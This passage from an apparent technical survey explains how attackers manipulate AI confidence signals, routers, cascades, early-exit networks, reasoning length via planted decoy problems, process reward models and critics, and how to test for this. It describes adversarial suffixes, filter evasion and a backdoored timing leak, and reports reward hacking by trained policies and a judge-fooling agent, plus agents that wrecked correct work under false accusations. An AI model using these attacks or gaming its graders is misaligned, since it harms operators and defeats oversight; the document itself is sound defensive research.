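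Attacks meant to change a model's answer can also change its confidence. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) measured entropy, perplexity and token probability while an attacker tampered with prompts to make models recall facts wrongly. The models were more uncertain when the attack succeeded than when it failed, and a classifier could use the difference as a hint that something was wrong. The confidence a model stated in words was a weaker hint. On film reviews that other researchers had altered to fool language models, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 14 points but its stated confidence fell by no more than 5. A calibration attack changes the confidence but not the answers, so it can't be detected from the answers.

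### Signals that come from repeated sampling

When a system measures confidence by running the model several times, the signal is noisy even without an attack. Suppose the insurer runs its agent ten times on each claim and uses the share of runs that agree as its confidence. If each run independently has a 0.70 probability of favouring payment of the fraudulent claim, at least eight of the ten will favour payment 38% of the time, which is enough to pass the threshold of 0.80. If an edit raises the probability to 0.85, the claim passes 82% of the time. Testing each version once cannot establish this difference, so the tester has to repeat the test many times on both versions and compare how often each one passes.

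When answers are sampled at random, a search that keeps every edit that produces a low confidence score will also keep some that scored low by chance. This may explain part of a result in Obadinma and Zhu. On the questions about misconceptions, the word-editing attack lowered Llama-3-8B's directly stated confidence in 19% of cases, but lowered the average confidence across three sampled answers in 67%. Only the sampled answers involved randomness. The tester can rule this out by running the final edited input again and counting only the new results.

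That average also doesn't measure agreement, so the experiment provides little evidence about how hard it is to make ten runs agree on a wrong answer.

Evidence on more recent systems comes mainly from the decision models. The *JevBreak* attacks that pushed confident decisions below the threshold were in effect underconfidence attacks on a 2026 product.

### How a visible confidence score helps an attacker search

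An attacker who wants the system to give a wrong answer can also use its confidence as a guide. Suppose a claimant may change five words, one candidate change in ten is helpful, and each helpful change adds 0.02 to the confidence. The claimant then needs all five changes to be helpful to raise the confidence from 0.70 to the 0.80 required to pass. If the system displays its confidence, the claimant can keep each change that helps and discard the rest, which takes about 50 tries, or 10 per word. If the system shows only whether the claim passed, a claimant who guesses all five changes at once succeeds about once in 100,000 tries.

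Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) measured how much this helps in *Confidence Elicitation*. Their attacker sees only the model's text, so it asks the model for several guesses with a confidence rating for each, and combines them into a rough probability. It then replaces words with synonyms, keeps each replacement that lowers confidence in the current answer, and stops when the answer changes. For each column, the comparison below uses the better of two rival searches that rely only on the answer.

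| Model and task | Success rate with confidence | Without | Queries per success with confidence | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 19.7% | 9.7% | 26 | 83 |
| Llama-3-8B, news topics | 30.7% | 26.7% | 42 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, yes-or-no questions | 45.7% | 29.7% | 11 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 17.9% | 16.1% | 25 | 73 |
| Mistral-7B, news topics | 38.3% | 26.4% | 43 | 77 |
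| Mistral-7B, yes-or-no questions | 39.3% | 31.0% | 11 | 21 |

The benefit is real but much smaller than in the claimant's example, because the rival searches first change enough words to flip the answer, then undo as many changes as they can while keeping the new answer, rather than guessing blindly. A fraudster could do the same by starting with a claim that passes easily and editing it step by step towards the false one.

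A confidence signal may help an attacker even when it is too weak to protect a decision. On the yes-or-no questions, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.66, but using it raised the attack's success rate from 29.7% to 45.7%.

Hiding the number takes away this step-by-step feedback, so attacks take longer and succeed less often. It doesn't stop an attacker who can prepare the attack on a similar model, infer from a quick payment that the claim passed, or ask the model for its confidence in plain language, as Formento and colleagues did. Hiding the score is still worthwhile for the insurer, since claimants have no use for it, but reviewers and auditors need to see it. Limiting resubmissions also helps, because each resubmitted claim is another query.

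### A test protocol

The test compares each input with an altered version, so everything else must stay the same, including the model version, the instructions, the sampling settings, the threshold and the method of computing confidence. The tester also decides in advance what the attacker may edit, how much they may change and how many queries they may make. In the insurer's fraud test, the attacker may edit the claim form and its attachments but not the internal instructions.

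1. Choose labelled cases near the threshold. The fraud test needs claims that the agent wrongly favours paying with a confidence of, say, 0.60 to 0.80. The overload test needs right decisions just above 0.80.
2. Run each unaltered case several times to measure ordinary noise.
3. Make random edits of the same size as a control, and record how far they move the confidence.
4. Search for edits that raise confidence and, separately, for edits that lower it. Reject any edit that changes the answer.
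5. Repeat the search without that restriction, and report those results apart from the rest.
6. Run every final input again and use only the fresh scores.
7. Repeat the search with the confidence hidden from the attacker, if real attackers will not see it.

A person should also read a sample of the altered inputs, because an automatic similarity score can miss edits that change the facts of a claim. Such edits may justify a different confidence.

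The main result is the share of cases that cross the threshold in each direction, compared with the shares for repeats and random edits. The supporting measures are average confidence before and after, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, ECE with the same bins, AUROC, and the median number of queries. The share of changed answers shows whether the restriction on changing the answer worked. The largest shift in confidence matters as well as the average, because an attacker chooses the best case.

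Measuring accuracy among the accepted decisions can reveal the attack. In the example of 100 decisions, this accuracy falls from 90% to zero. Accuracy over all the cases stays the same, because the search rejects every edit that would change it.

Even if a tester runs the search on 300 fraudulent claims and none crosses the threshold, the search's true success rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to claims like those in the test and to the tester's search, and a fraudster may have a better search.

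## Testing the rules that call a stronger model or more computation

Routers, cascades and some neural networks use a confidence signal to set how much computation each request gets. An attacker who manipulates the signal can raise the operator's computing costs, or prevent a hard request from reaching the model that would have handled it properly.

### Routers

A router chooses a model before there is an answer to assess, so it scores the request for difficulty and sends it to the strong model if the score reaches a threshold. Shafran and colleagues attacked four open-source routers. One compares the request with past requests for which the better model is known, one learns to score how well each model suits a request, one is a small text classifier, and one is a language model that rates difficulty from 1 to 5. The researchers set the thresholds so that about half of ordinary requests would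 go to the strong model. A threshold chosen on chat requests sent about 98% of exam and maths questions to the strong model even without an attack, so each kind of workload needed its own threshold.

The attack puts a short, meaningless string in front of a request. To build the string, the attacker changes one token at a time and keeps the changes that raise the router's difficulty score. The search doesn't need a real request, because a string that scores high by itself usually works in front of real requests too. The search took at most about half an hour on one graphics processor. Telling the router in plain words to treat a request as complex did little, possibly because three of the four routers don't follow instructions at all. In Obadinma and Zhu's tests, by contrast, plain instructions changed GPT-3.5's stated confidence a lot.

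Shafran and colleagues report an "upgrade rate", the share of requests that would have gone to the weak model but went to the strong one after the attacker added the string. When the attacker knew the router's internals, this rate was between 73 and 100% in all twelve combinations of router and question set, and no request moved from the strong model to the weak one. In a harder test, the attacker built a string for each request on one router and used it against another. The upgrade rate ranged from 11 to 100%, with a median of 74%. The four lowest rates came from multiple-choice exam questions.

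The team also tried 40 strings, built on the open-source routers, against commercial services in late 2024. The services have probably changed since.

| Service | Ordinary requests sent to the strong model | Upgrade rate | Cost of 72 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79 to 91% | $0.13, rising to between $0.21 and $0.23 |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15 to 21% | Not reported |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 100% with 9 of the strings, 0% with the other 31 | $0.03, rising to $0.25 with the 9 strings |

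NotDiamond looks the most robust, but it sent only about 13 of the 72 requests to the weak model in the first place, so its upgrade rate of 21% amounts to about three requests. This attacker has little to gain from a router that already sends most requests to the strong model, but such a router also saves its owner little money.

The strings rarely made the answers worse. Some models' responses mentioned the jumbled characters before answering the question. Whether the attacker gets better answers depends on how much better the strong model is than the weak one. With GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, depending on the router. In an earlier pairing, the two models scored 66% and 64% on exam questions, and rerouting made little difference.

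Filtering out unusual text worked until the attacker took it into account. The strings have very high perplexity, and on the maths problems a filter with a perplexity threshold of 55 caught 97% of the altered requests sent to one router while flagging 3% of ordinary ones. The team then changed the search to also keep the string's perplexity close to that of an ordinary request. When tested on one such string, the same filter caught nothing. Across ten strings per router, perplexity separated altered from ordinary maths problems with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.71, and on the other question sets it did little better than chance. The change lowered the attack's success rate in most cases, but upgrade rates still ranged from 51 to 100%.

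A good language model could spot or reword strange requests, but this would add a model call to every request and could cancel the savings from routing. Shafran and colleagues also suggest watching for users whose requests go to the strong model unusually often. If half of ordinary requests go there, the chance that 20 in a row do so is about one in a million. An attacker could avoid this check by opening a new account for each request.

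### Forcing a cascade to defer

A cascade's choice depends instead on the weak model's confidence in its own answer. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked cascades that answer questions about images. The attacker's goal is arbitrage, which here means getting the strong model's answers at the provider's expense. The attacker can change the image but not the question, and doesn't know the cascade's threshold or which confidence signal it uses. To build the attack, the attacker needs access to the internals of the weak model or a closely related model.

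Because the signal is unknown, the attack changes how the model's probability is spread across tokens, which affects most signals. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step, its token probability is high, its entropy and perplexity are low, and repeated samples agree. Spreading the probability over more tokens makes all of these indicate lower confidence.

The simplest target would be a uniform distribution, with every token equally likely. This throws away what the model had worked out about which tokens are plausible, and Liu and colleagues expected that the changes to the image needed to reach it would also harm the strong model's answer. They chose a flattened copy of the weak model's own distribution instead. If z_t stands for the raw scores that the model gives to the possible tokens at step t on the clean image, the target is:

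q_t = softmax(z_t / T), with T > 1

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and a larger T makes them more even without changing their order. With T = 3, for example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of other tokens, and flattening raises the unlikely ones too, so the top token can fall much further than this. The attacker then searches for the change to the image that minimises

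average over images and steps of D_KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

where p_t is the weak model's distribution when it sees the altered image. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

The strong model can still answer because the attack doesn't change the picture's content. It shrinks the picture slightly and puts a patterned frame around it. On an image of 448 by 448 pixels, the frame is 16 pixels wide and covers about 14% of the area, and the picture inside is 7% smaller in width and height. The attacker computes the frame once and reuses it on every image.

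The team tested three signals on two weak models: the probability of the answer token, the inverse of perplexity, and the overlap in wording between five sampled responses. These are the average values on MMMU, a set of college-level questions:

| Signal | Gemma4-E2B, before and after | Qwen3-VL-2B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.87, 0.04 | 0.73, 0.09 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.86, 0.49 | 0.80, 0.59 |
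| Overlap between samples | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.48, 0.24 |

The overlap signal fell further than it appears to in the table, because its formula also compares each of the five responses with itself and so can never go below 0.20. Without those comparisons, Qwen's overlap fell from 0.35 to 0.05.

An answer probability of 0.04 also means that the weak model may no longer be choosing among the answer letters. If its most likely token has a probability of 0.04, at least 25 tokens share the total, which is too many for a choice between a few options. The attack can still work, because the cascade discards the weak model's answer. Unlike a calibration attack, it only has to keep the question answerable for the next model.

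With thresholds set on clean images, the attack pushed the share of deferred questions close to 100% at most settings, including those where the cascade normally deferred few. Blurring the image hardly changed the rate, and an added instruction to argue against the first choice raised it only moderately. A frame built on one question set worked almost as well on the other two. The attacker also got more right answers:

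| Weak model | Question set (test items) | Normal accuracy, 10% deferred | Normal accuracy, 30% deferred | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E2B | MMBench (117) | 74.4% | 81.2% | 89.7% |
| Gemma4-E2B | MMMU (910) | 40.2% | 43.4% | 55.1% |
| Gemma4-E2B | ScienceQA (2,017) | 74.8% | 80.1% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MMBench (117) | 80.2% | 85.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MMMU (910) | 42.0% | 47.9% | 59.7% |
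| Qwen3-VL-2B | ScienceQA (2,017) | 88.4% | 93.8% | 94.9% |

An attacker gains less when the cascade already defers more questions. On ScienceQA, an attacker gains 6.5 points against the Qwen cascade if the cascade normally defers 10% of questions, but only about one point if it normally defers 30%.

Liu and colleagues tried three common ways of cleaning an image before the model sees it. Reducing the number of colours had little effect. Random noise weakened the attack only when the cascade was set to defer few questions. JPEG compression helped most but did not bring the cascade back to normal. None of the three removes the frame. Cropping the edge of each image is an obvious further test, and would probably stop this version of the attack. But when the team spread the changes over the whole image, the Gemma cascade's accuracy on MMBench still rose from 74.4 to 86.3% with answer probability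 as the signal. With overlap between samples as the signal, it rose only to 75.2%, so overlap may be harder to disturb without a frame.

The experiments showed near-total rerouting only under narrow conditions. All the questions are multiple-choice, which makes the first token unusually important. The attack still raised accuracy in every case when the team swapped in a strong model from another family, but the weak model was always the one the frame was built for. The experiments therefore don't show how well a frame works against a weak model that the attacker has never had access to. MMBench has only 117 test questions, so one question is worth 0.85 points. Gemma's gain there is 18 questions, too many to be noise. But the experiments that justify the design used the same 117 questions, and with answer probability at the 10% setting, the 16-pixel frame beat a 4-pixel one by a single question.

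Those experiments also don't prove the case for the flattened target. Aiming for a uniform distribution gave 72.7% accuracy at the same setting, slightly below the normal cascade. This could mean that the frame damaged the strong model's answers, as the team feared, or that it failed to lower the weak model's confidence and few questions reached the strong model, but accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

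### What a forced deferral costs

If a call to the weak model costs w, a call to the strong one costs s, and the cascade defers a fraction d of requests, the average cost per request is:

cost = w + d × s

Suppose the insurer's agent is itself a cascade, in which a cheap model reads every claim at a cost of 1 unit and a strong model, at 20 units, reads the 10% of claims on which the cheap one is unsure. The average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 units per claim, or 30,000 units a day for 10,000 claims. If an attacker forces every claim to the strong model, the average rises to 21 units and the daily total to 210,000. Using only the strong model would cost 200,000. The cascade costs more than that once it defers more than 95% of claims, because it still runs the cheap model on every claim and discards the answer whenever it defers. A router doesn't run the cheap model first, so if its own scoring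 is nearly free, an attacker can raise its cost to at most about 20 units per request.

If a fraction a of requests always forces a deferral and the rest behave normally, the average cost is 3 + 18a. Attackers who send one request in six therefore double the average cost, from 3 to 6.

The provider gets few additional right answers for the extra money. On MMBench, raising the Gemma cascade's deferral rate from 10% to 30% adds 20 strong calls and 6.8 right answers per 100 questions, or about 59 units per additional right answer at the insurer's prices. Raising it from 30% to 100%, which the normal threshold is meant to prevent, adds 70 calls and 8.5 right answers, or about 165 units per additional right answer.

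### Attacking the answer and the stopping decision together

Attackers who want worse answers from a cascade can target both the weak model's answer and the decision to accept it. In *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), Sun, Chen and Li attacked 33 combinations of models in cascades where a separate small model reads the request and the weak model's answer, then decides whether to stop. The attacker adds a short suffix to the request, built from alternating parts. One part makes the weak model answer wrongly, and the next changes the stopping decision, preferably without correcting the error. The attacker can then make the system accept the wrong answers, which lowers accuracy, or send the requests to a stronger model, which raises cost.

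The study's headline figures are a fall of up to 84.6% in accuracy and a rise of up to 148.9% in token cost. Both are relative changes, and they come from different attacks on different cascades. The first is a fall from 81.0 to 12.5% on reading-comprehension questions in a three-model cascade. The second comes from a two-model cascade on the same question set, with these results on 200 questions (token cost is weighted by model size):

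| Condition | Sent to the strong model | Token cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42% | 102 | 84.0% |
| Random text added | 77.5% | 215 | 68.5% |
| Attack on cost | 91% | 255 | 66.0% |
| Attack on accuracy | 26% | 61 | 16.0% |
| Strong model alone, no attack | 100% | 277 | 86.5% |

Random text caused about three-quarters of the largest rise in cost. This cascade sends almost any odd-looking request to the strong model, so someone who wants to waste the owner's money hardly needs an optimised attack. Optimisation mattered much more for lowering accuracy, which fell by 15.5 points with random text and 68 with the optimised suffix.

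The attack on cost cut the cascade's saving over the strong model alone from 63% to 8%. It also lowered accuracy, even though nine in ten questions reached the strong model. A saboteur might add such a suffix, but the user in *Forced Deferral* would have no reason to.

Attacks built on small open models also worked on commercial ones. Sun and colleagues built a suffix using a cascade that started with GPT-2, a 2019 model, then added it to requests for a cascade of Grok-3-mini and Claude Opus 4.5. The cascade's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 74.5%, while Claude Opus 4.5 alone still scored 88.0% on the same altered requests. The average cost fell from $0.38 to $0.21 because more requests stopped at the cheaper model, so an owner who monitored only cost would have seen a saving.

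### Whether the weakness is structural

Sun and colleagues argue that the weakness comes from the design of cascades and not from the particular models in them. Their argument compares a cascade with its own strong model. Let S be the set of requests that stop at the weak model. The two systems give the same answer to every other request, so for a cascade of two models:

Pr(cascade wrong) − Pr(strong wrong) = Pr(S) × [Pr(weak wrong | S) − Pr(strong wrong | S)]

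If the strong model is more accurate than the weak one on the requests in S, the cascade makes more mistakes than the strong model would alone. An attacker can widen the gap by putting more requests into S or by making the weak model fail on those already there.

The equation is correct, but the condition does not always hold. On 200 news headlines about gold, one of the paper's cascades scored 78.0% with no attack, while its strong model alone scored 76.0%. The cascade stopped at the weak model on about 90 headlines, and on those the weak model must have been right four more times than the strong model would have been. A good stopping rule can identify cases the weak model handles better, so a cascade is not necessarily less accurate than its strongest model.

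Under attack, the condition held easily. With the suffix added to the same headlines, the weak model scored 16.0%, the strong model 63.0% and the cascade 21.0%, only five points above its weak model. The part of the argument that generalises is that an attacker who controls the stopping decision chooses which model answers. Stopping every request early makes the cascade only as accurate as its weak model under attack, while sending every request on makes it as accurate as its strong model but uses more computation. The danger therefore depends on how badly the weak model does on altered requests, which a tester can measure directly. Replacing the strong model with a better one does not help with requests that never reach it.

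An attack on the headlines cut accuracy from 78% to 23%, and the defences that Sun and colleagues tried recovered only part of the loss. Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the suffix raised accuracy to 29%. Filters that trimmed text with high perplexity, odd symbols or unusually short tokens raised it to between 41.5% and 50%. Stricter filters caught more attacks but interfered with more ordinary requests. At its strictest, the filter for short tokens stopped 79% of attacks and wrongly altered 45.5% of clean headlines. The suffixes were not designed to evade filters, and Shafran and colleagues' work suggests that an attacker who tried to evade them would do better.

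### Networks that stop partway

A multi-exit network makes the same kind of decision inside one model. It has small classifiers, called exits, attached to some intermediate layers. If an exit is confident enough, the network returns that exit's answer and skips the remaining layers.

*A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) presented an early attack on this rule, called DeepSloth. The paper measured how well a network uses its exits by its efficacy, which is near 1 when most inputs stop very early and 0 when none do. Ordinary attacks, which try to cause wrong answers, often made the networks stop sooner. One such attack cut a ResNet-56 network's accuracy from 87% to 1% but raised its efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82, because the network was confidently wrong from an early layer. DeepSloth instead pushed the prediction at every exit towards a uniform distribution, which reduced efficacy by 90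 to 100%.

The delay is worse when the early layers run on a small device and the rest run in the cloud, since each missed exit also means sending data over the network. In this setup, DeepSloth multiplied response time by 1.5 to 5. A single change reused on every image was weaker, reducing efficacy by 5 to 45%. Training the network on attacked examples, the standard defence against attacks that cause wrong answers, gave limited protection against the slowdown. A team that has tested a network only for wrong answers therefore knows little about whether an attacker can slow it down.

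The time a network takes can also reveal information about its input. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a cloud company that supplies an image model and runs it on protected hardware. The company cannot see the customers' images or the model's answers, but it can time each request. Before handing over the model, the company trains it to be confident at one chosen exit for images with some private property, and unconfident there for all others. The model should also be unconfident at earlier exits for images with the property, so that they don't stop too soon. The company can then tell from the response time which exit an image took, with more than 99% accuracy in the team's tests, and from the exit whether the image probably has the property.

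The company learns only this one property of the image. Across ten properties, an average of 79% of the images it flagged had the property, and it flagged 71% of the images that had it. The average F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best method that did not tamper with the model. The attack was weakest on microscope images of breast tissue, where, for at least one property, fewer than half of the flagged images had it.

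The customer would see little wrong, because accuracy fell by at most 1.3% and sometimes rose, and in eight of the ten cases the network was nearly as fast as before. In one test, the property the supplier chose was being a white man, which applied to 14.5% of the faces. About 79% of those faces left at the chosen exit, while the reported figures imply that only about 0.5% of the others did. A tester who compared these two groups would notice the difference at once, but the supplier can choose any property, so the tester has to guess which one to check.

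These experiments used image classifiers, and the attacker supplied the model, but the timing leak is more general. Shafran and colleagues expect that response times could also reveal which model a router has chosen, and a cascade also takes longer when it defers.

### Reasoning models with no visible threshold

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Many systems don't use a separate confidence score to decide when it should stop. Instead, the model stops reasoning when it produces an end-of-reasoning token. An attacker can still influence when this happens through the text the model reads.

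In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a model reason for longer without sending it a request. They planted decoy problems, which take many steps to solve, in web text that a model would retrieve to answer a user's question. The model worked on the decoy as well, and its reasoning grew by up to 18 times on one question set and 46 times on another. Its answer still fitted the question, so the user might notice only a delay, while whoever runs the model pays for the extra tokens.

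Without a threshold, the tester has to use the length of the reasoning as the signal. The tester runs each case several times with the original page, with a decoy added, and with harmless text of the same length added instead. The harmless text is needed because a longer page may by itself lead to longer reasoning. The tester should also repeat the test with the system's token limit in place. Suppose the insurer's agent normally needs 2,000 tokens to think through a claim and may use at most 8,000. If it spends the first 7,000 on a decoy, only 1,000 are left for the claim, so the attack may make the decision worse even though the limit caps the computation.

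### What to measure

A test has to measure deferral rate, cost and accuracy together, because any one of them can look good while another gets worse. The attack in *Forced Deferral* raises all three, so it would look like an improvement in a test that measured only accuracy. Sun and colleagues' attack on cost raises deferrals and cost but lowers accuracy. Their attack on accuracy lowers all three, and the lower cost makes the system look efficient.

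The tester should take these measurements at the threshold the deployed system uses, on the kind of requests it receives. An attack can raise deferrals by up to 90 percentage points in a cascade that normally defers 10% of requests, but by at most 18 points in one that defers 82%. If the threshold was set on different traffic, the system may already be sending nearly everything to the strong model before any attack.

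The test needs four versions of each case: the unaltered one, the usual random control, one attacked to cause deferral and one attacked to prevent it. The tester records which model answered, whether the answer was right, how long it took and what every call cost, including calls for weak-model answers that the system discarded. Running the weak and strong models separately on all four versions also helps. If accuracy falls and the strong model alone does equally badly on the altered requests, the text itself caused the harm, but if the strong model alone does well, the stopping rule caused it.

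The results should list attacked requests separately, because an overall average can hide the attack. If one claim in a hundred in the insurer's cascade carries the attack, the average cost per claim rises only from 3 to 3.18 units, and an ordinary busy week could also produce that 6% increase.

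## Testing quality scores that choose between answers and plans

Many agents write several answers or plans and use a quality score to choose among them, instead of comparing one confidence value with a threshold. To change the choice, an attacker has to raise one candidate's score relative to the others or lower the score of the best one. Adding 0.1 to every score might push a claim over a threshold, but the agent would still choose the same plan.

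### How a score picks a plan

In best-of-n selection, the agent writes n complete answers, a verifier scores each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring answer. In tree search, the agent proposes several possible next steps and the system continues from the best-scoring ones, so the score controls many small choices instead of one large one. In revision after criticism, a critic gives a written verdict on a draft instead of a numerical score, and the agent decides whether to change the draft.

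A process reward model, which rates reasoning step by step, bases each score on the question q and all the steps so far:

r_i = PRM(q, s₁, …, s_i)

The system must then combine the step scores into one. Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Its overall score is 0.9 if the system uses the last step's score, 0.7 if it uses the mean and 0.1 if it uses the minimum. How much one bad step lowers the overall score depends on this rule, so a tester has to treat the rule as part of the verifier.

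### Why more search increases the exposure

Suppose the insurer's agent drafts n plans for each claim and a verifier picks one. One draft in 20 happens to contain a feature that wins an undeserved top score, such as a paragraph declaring that the agent has checked every document. If the drafts are independent, the chance that the system selects a plan with this feature is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If one draft in twenty has the feature, the chance that at least one draft has it is 56% with 16 drafts and 96% with 64. If a claimant can word the claim so that one draft in ten has the feature, the chance with 16 drafts rises to 81%.

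More drafts also raise the chance that at least one is right, which can hide the problem. Suppose 30% of drafts are right, 65% are wrong in ways the verifier always detects, and 5% are wrong but carry the winning feature. With n drafts, the system picks a right plan with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.65ⁿ.

| Drafts | Plan with the feature wins | Right plan wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 4 | 19% | 64% |
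| 6 | 26% | 66% |
| 16 | 56% | 44% |
| 64 | 96% | 4% |

A tester who tried one draft and then four would see the success rate double and might conclude that 64 would be better still. Tree search quickly increases the number of options scored. An agent that compares four options at each of ten steps scores 40 options, and with the same 5% flaw, its plan has an 87% chance of including at least one undeserving step.

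### Process reward models under attack

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested open process reward models for mathematics in three tiers of increasing pressure. The models were Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, with 7 billion. The team used the last step's score for Skywork, which estimates the chance of success, and the lowest step score for Qwen, which looks for the first error.

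The first tier made fixed edits to existing solutions, without any search. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, changed the scores of both 7-billion-parameter models by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Edits that broke the logic had uneven effects. When the team changed the numbers in a question but left the solution alone, the average score fell by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. When it added a false assumption to the reasoning, the average fell by 0.78 for Qwen but only 0.15 for Skywork, and many of the corrupted solutions kept high scores even with Qwen. It is unclear which model is better at detecting that a solution belongs to a different question. The paper says Skywork is much better, but Skywork's average score fell by only 0.20, compared with 0.32 for Qwen.

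In the second tier, the team used the models' internals to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that raise the score of flawed reasoning. It built each string using eight flawed solutions to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and tested it on eight from 2025. On the new solutions, the average score from the small Skywork model rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. Qwen's score also fell on the solutions used to build the string, so the search failed on that model, but this doesn't prove that no such string exists. The evidence that a single string can raise scores across different solutions therefore comes from one small model and 16 solutions.

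The third tier trained a small language model to solve the 2024 problems, with the process reward model's score as its only reward. With the small Skywork model as the scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%, or about one problem in 30. With Qwen as the scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence scored well because it contained no errors to penalize.

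The team then reworded the Skywork-trained model's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Their average score dropped from 0.64 to 0.47. Solutions from the untrained model averaged 0.25, so style accounted for 0.17 of the 0.39 gain, or 43%. The other 57% survived rewording, but little of it reflected better reasoning, given how few problems the model had solved in training. In the first tier, style had barely affected the scores from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, so a test with ordinary rewording may not show how much style matters once a model has been trained to raise the score.

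A system that averages step scores is open to padding. If a solution has k steps with a mean score of r̄, adding m steps with a mean score of ū changes the overall mean by:

m/(k + m) × (ū − r̄)

Adding four confident sentences that score 0.95 to the four-step solution above raises its mean from 0.70 to 0.825. The minimum stays at 0.1, because adding steps can never raise it. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) tested this on Qwen with school maths problems, using edits that made a right answer wrong. They found 44 edits that raised the mean score, by up to 0.294, but only one that raised the minimum. On harder problems, 41 edits raised the mean and 19 raised the minimum, though the minimum never rose by more than 0.02. Padding worked even without a deceptive claim.

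Taking the minimum does not always prevent inflated scores. Qwen gave full marks to an empty promise even when using the minimum, and an attacker who can rewrite the weakest step can raise the score directly. The effect also depends on the model. Shihab and Afrin found hundreds of edits that raised the score of a different process reward model, from the RLHFlow project, but none raised it by more than 0.005.

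### An attacker and a policy in training

The strings in the second tier and the empty sentence in the third exploit the same kind of weakness, but they have different sources and need different tests. An outside attacker must get text into a candidate answer, usually by planting it in something the agent reads. An attack like the one in the second tier also requires a copy of the verifier. The attacker can affect only the cases they can reach.

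A policy in training can exploit a quality score without access or intent. It produces many outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Any trick it finds for raising the score then appears in all its work, and controls on who can edit the inputs don't prevent this. Best-of-n selection applies a milder form of the same pressure because it also keeps the highest-scoring output.

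*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents operate simulated phone apps. A verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending an e-mail, with a reference solution. It checks fixed items like names and dates exactly and uses a language model to judge free text. During training, an agent learned to fill its messages with code-like strings that overwhelmed the language model judge into accepting them. The team stopped this by adding a check on the style of the text.

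### False criticism as an attack

A critic's verdict can be wrong because the critic is careless or malicious, or because someone has planted text in what it reads. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give up right answers in response to such verdicts. They told each model to weigh the criticism and revise its answer only when warranted.

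Criticism without any evidence was enough to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on school science questions from 96.5% to 76.0%. When the critic invented studies and statistics, accuracy fell to 54.6%. That critic attacked every answer, right or wrong. Another critic spoke up only when the answer was right, so the whole fall in accuracy under that critic consists of right answers that the model abandoned:

| Model | School science: right answers abandoned | Graduate science: right answers abandoned |
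|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30% | 66% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 15% |

The reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, held up much better, though they did less well on harder questions. Over four rounds of criticism, GPT-4o and Qwen often switched back and forth between right and wrong answers, while o4-mini mostly did not.

The critic lowered accuracy most when it quoted real web pages that supported a different answer. The accuracy of most models then fell by more than half. However, the test kept only questions for which a search found such pages in all three attempts, and some of those questions may have more than one defensible answer, so the result applies more to disputed facts than to settled ones.

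More recent work separates yielding to false criticism from yielding to criticism in general. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, challenged seven models both when they were right and when they were wrong. If H is the share of valid corrections a model accepts and F the share of false ones, its discrimination is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that accepts 90% of valid corrections and 60% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.03, and so does a model that accepts 60% of valid corrections and 22% of false ones. The second model is no better at telling valid corrections from false ones. It accepts fewer of both, so it looks far more robust in a test that uses only false criticism.

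When a criticism cited a source that the model could not look up, five of the seven models conceded more readily, and four of them became worse at telling valid corrections from false ones. More forceful wording added little. Only the two GPT-6 models told valid and false corrections apart well. Evidence attached to criticism therefore influences an agent even when the agent cannot check it and should give it the least weight.

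A model that gives in verbally does not always go on to act harmfully. Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule, including some that readily gave up correct answers.

Agents did much worse when they had no way to settle the dispute. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 recent models work that was already correct, then falsely blamed it for a fault. The agents had records supporting the work, but the facts that would have disproved the accusation were in outside systems they couldn't reach. Agents damaged the work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and in about 60% with the two worst models. In one task, GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that deleting a certificate setting would take a website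 off its secure connection, and deleted it anyway. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7% of runs, and in well over half of those it had first cited the evidence that the work was sound. Accusations from someone in authority caused more harm than accusations backed by supposed evidence. All the accusations were false, so these figures don't show which models would also have ignored a true one.

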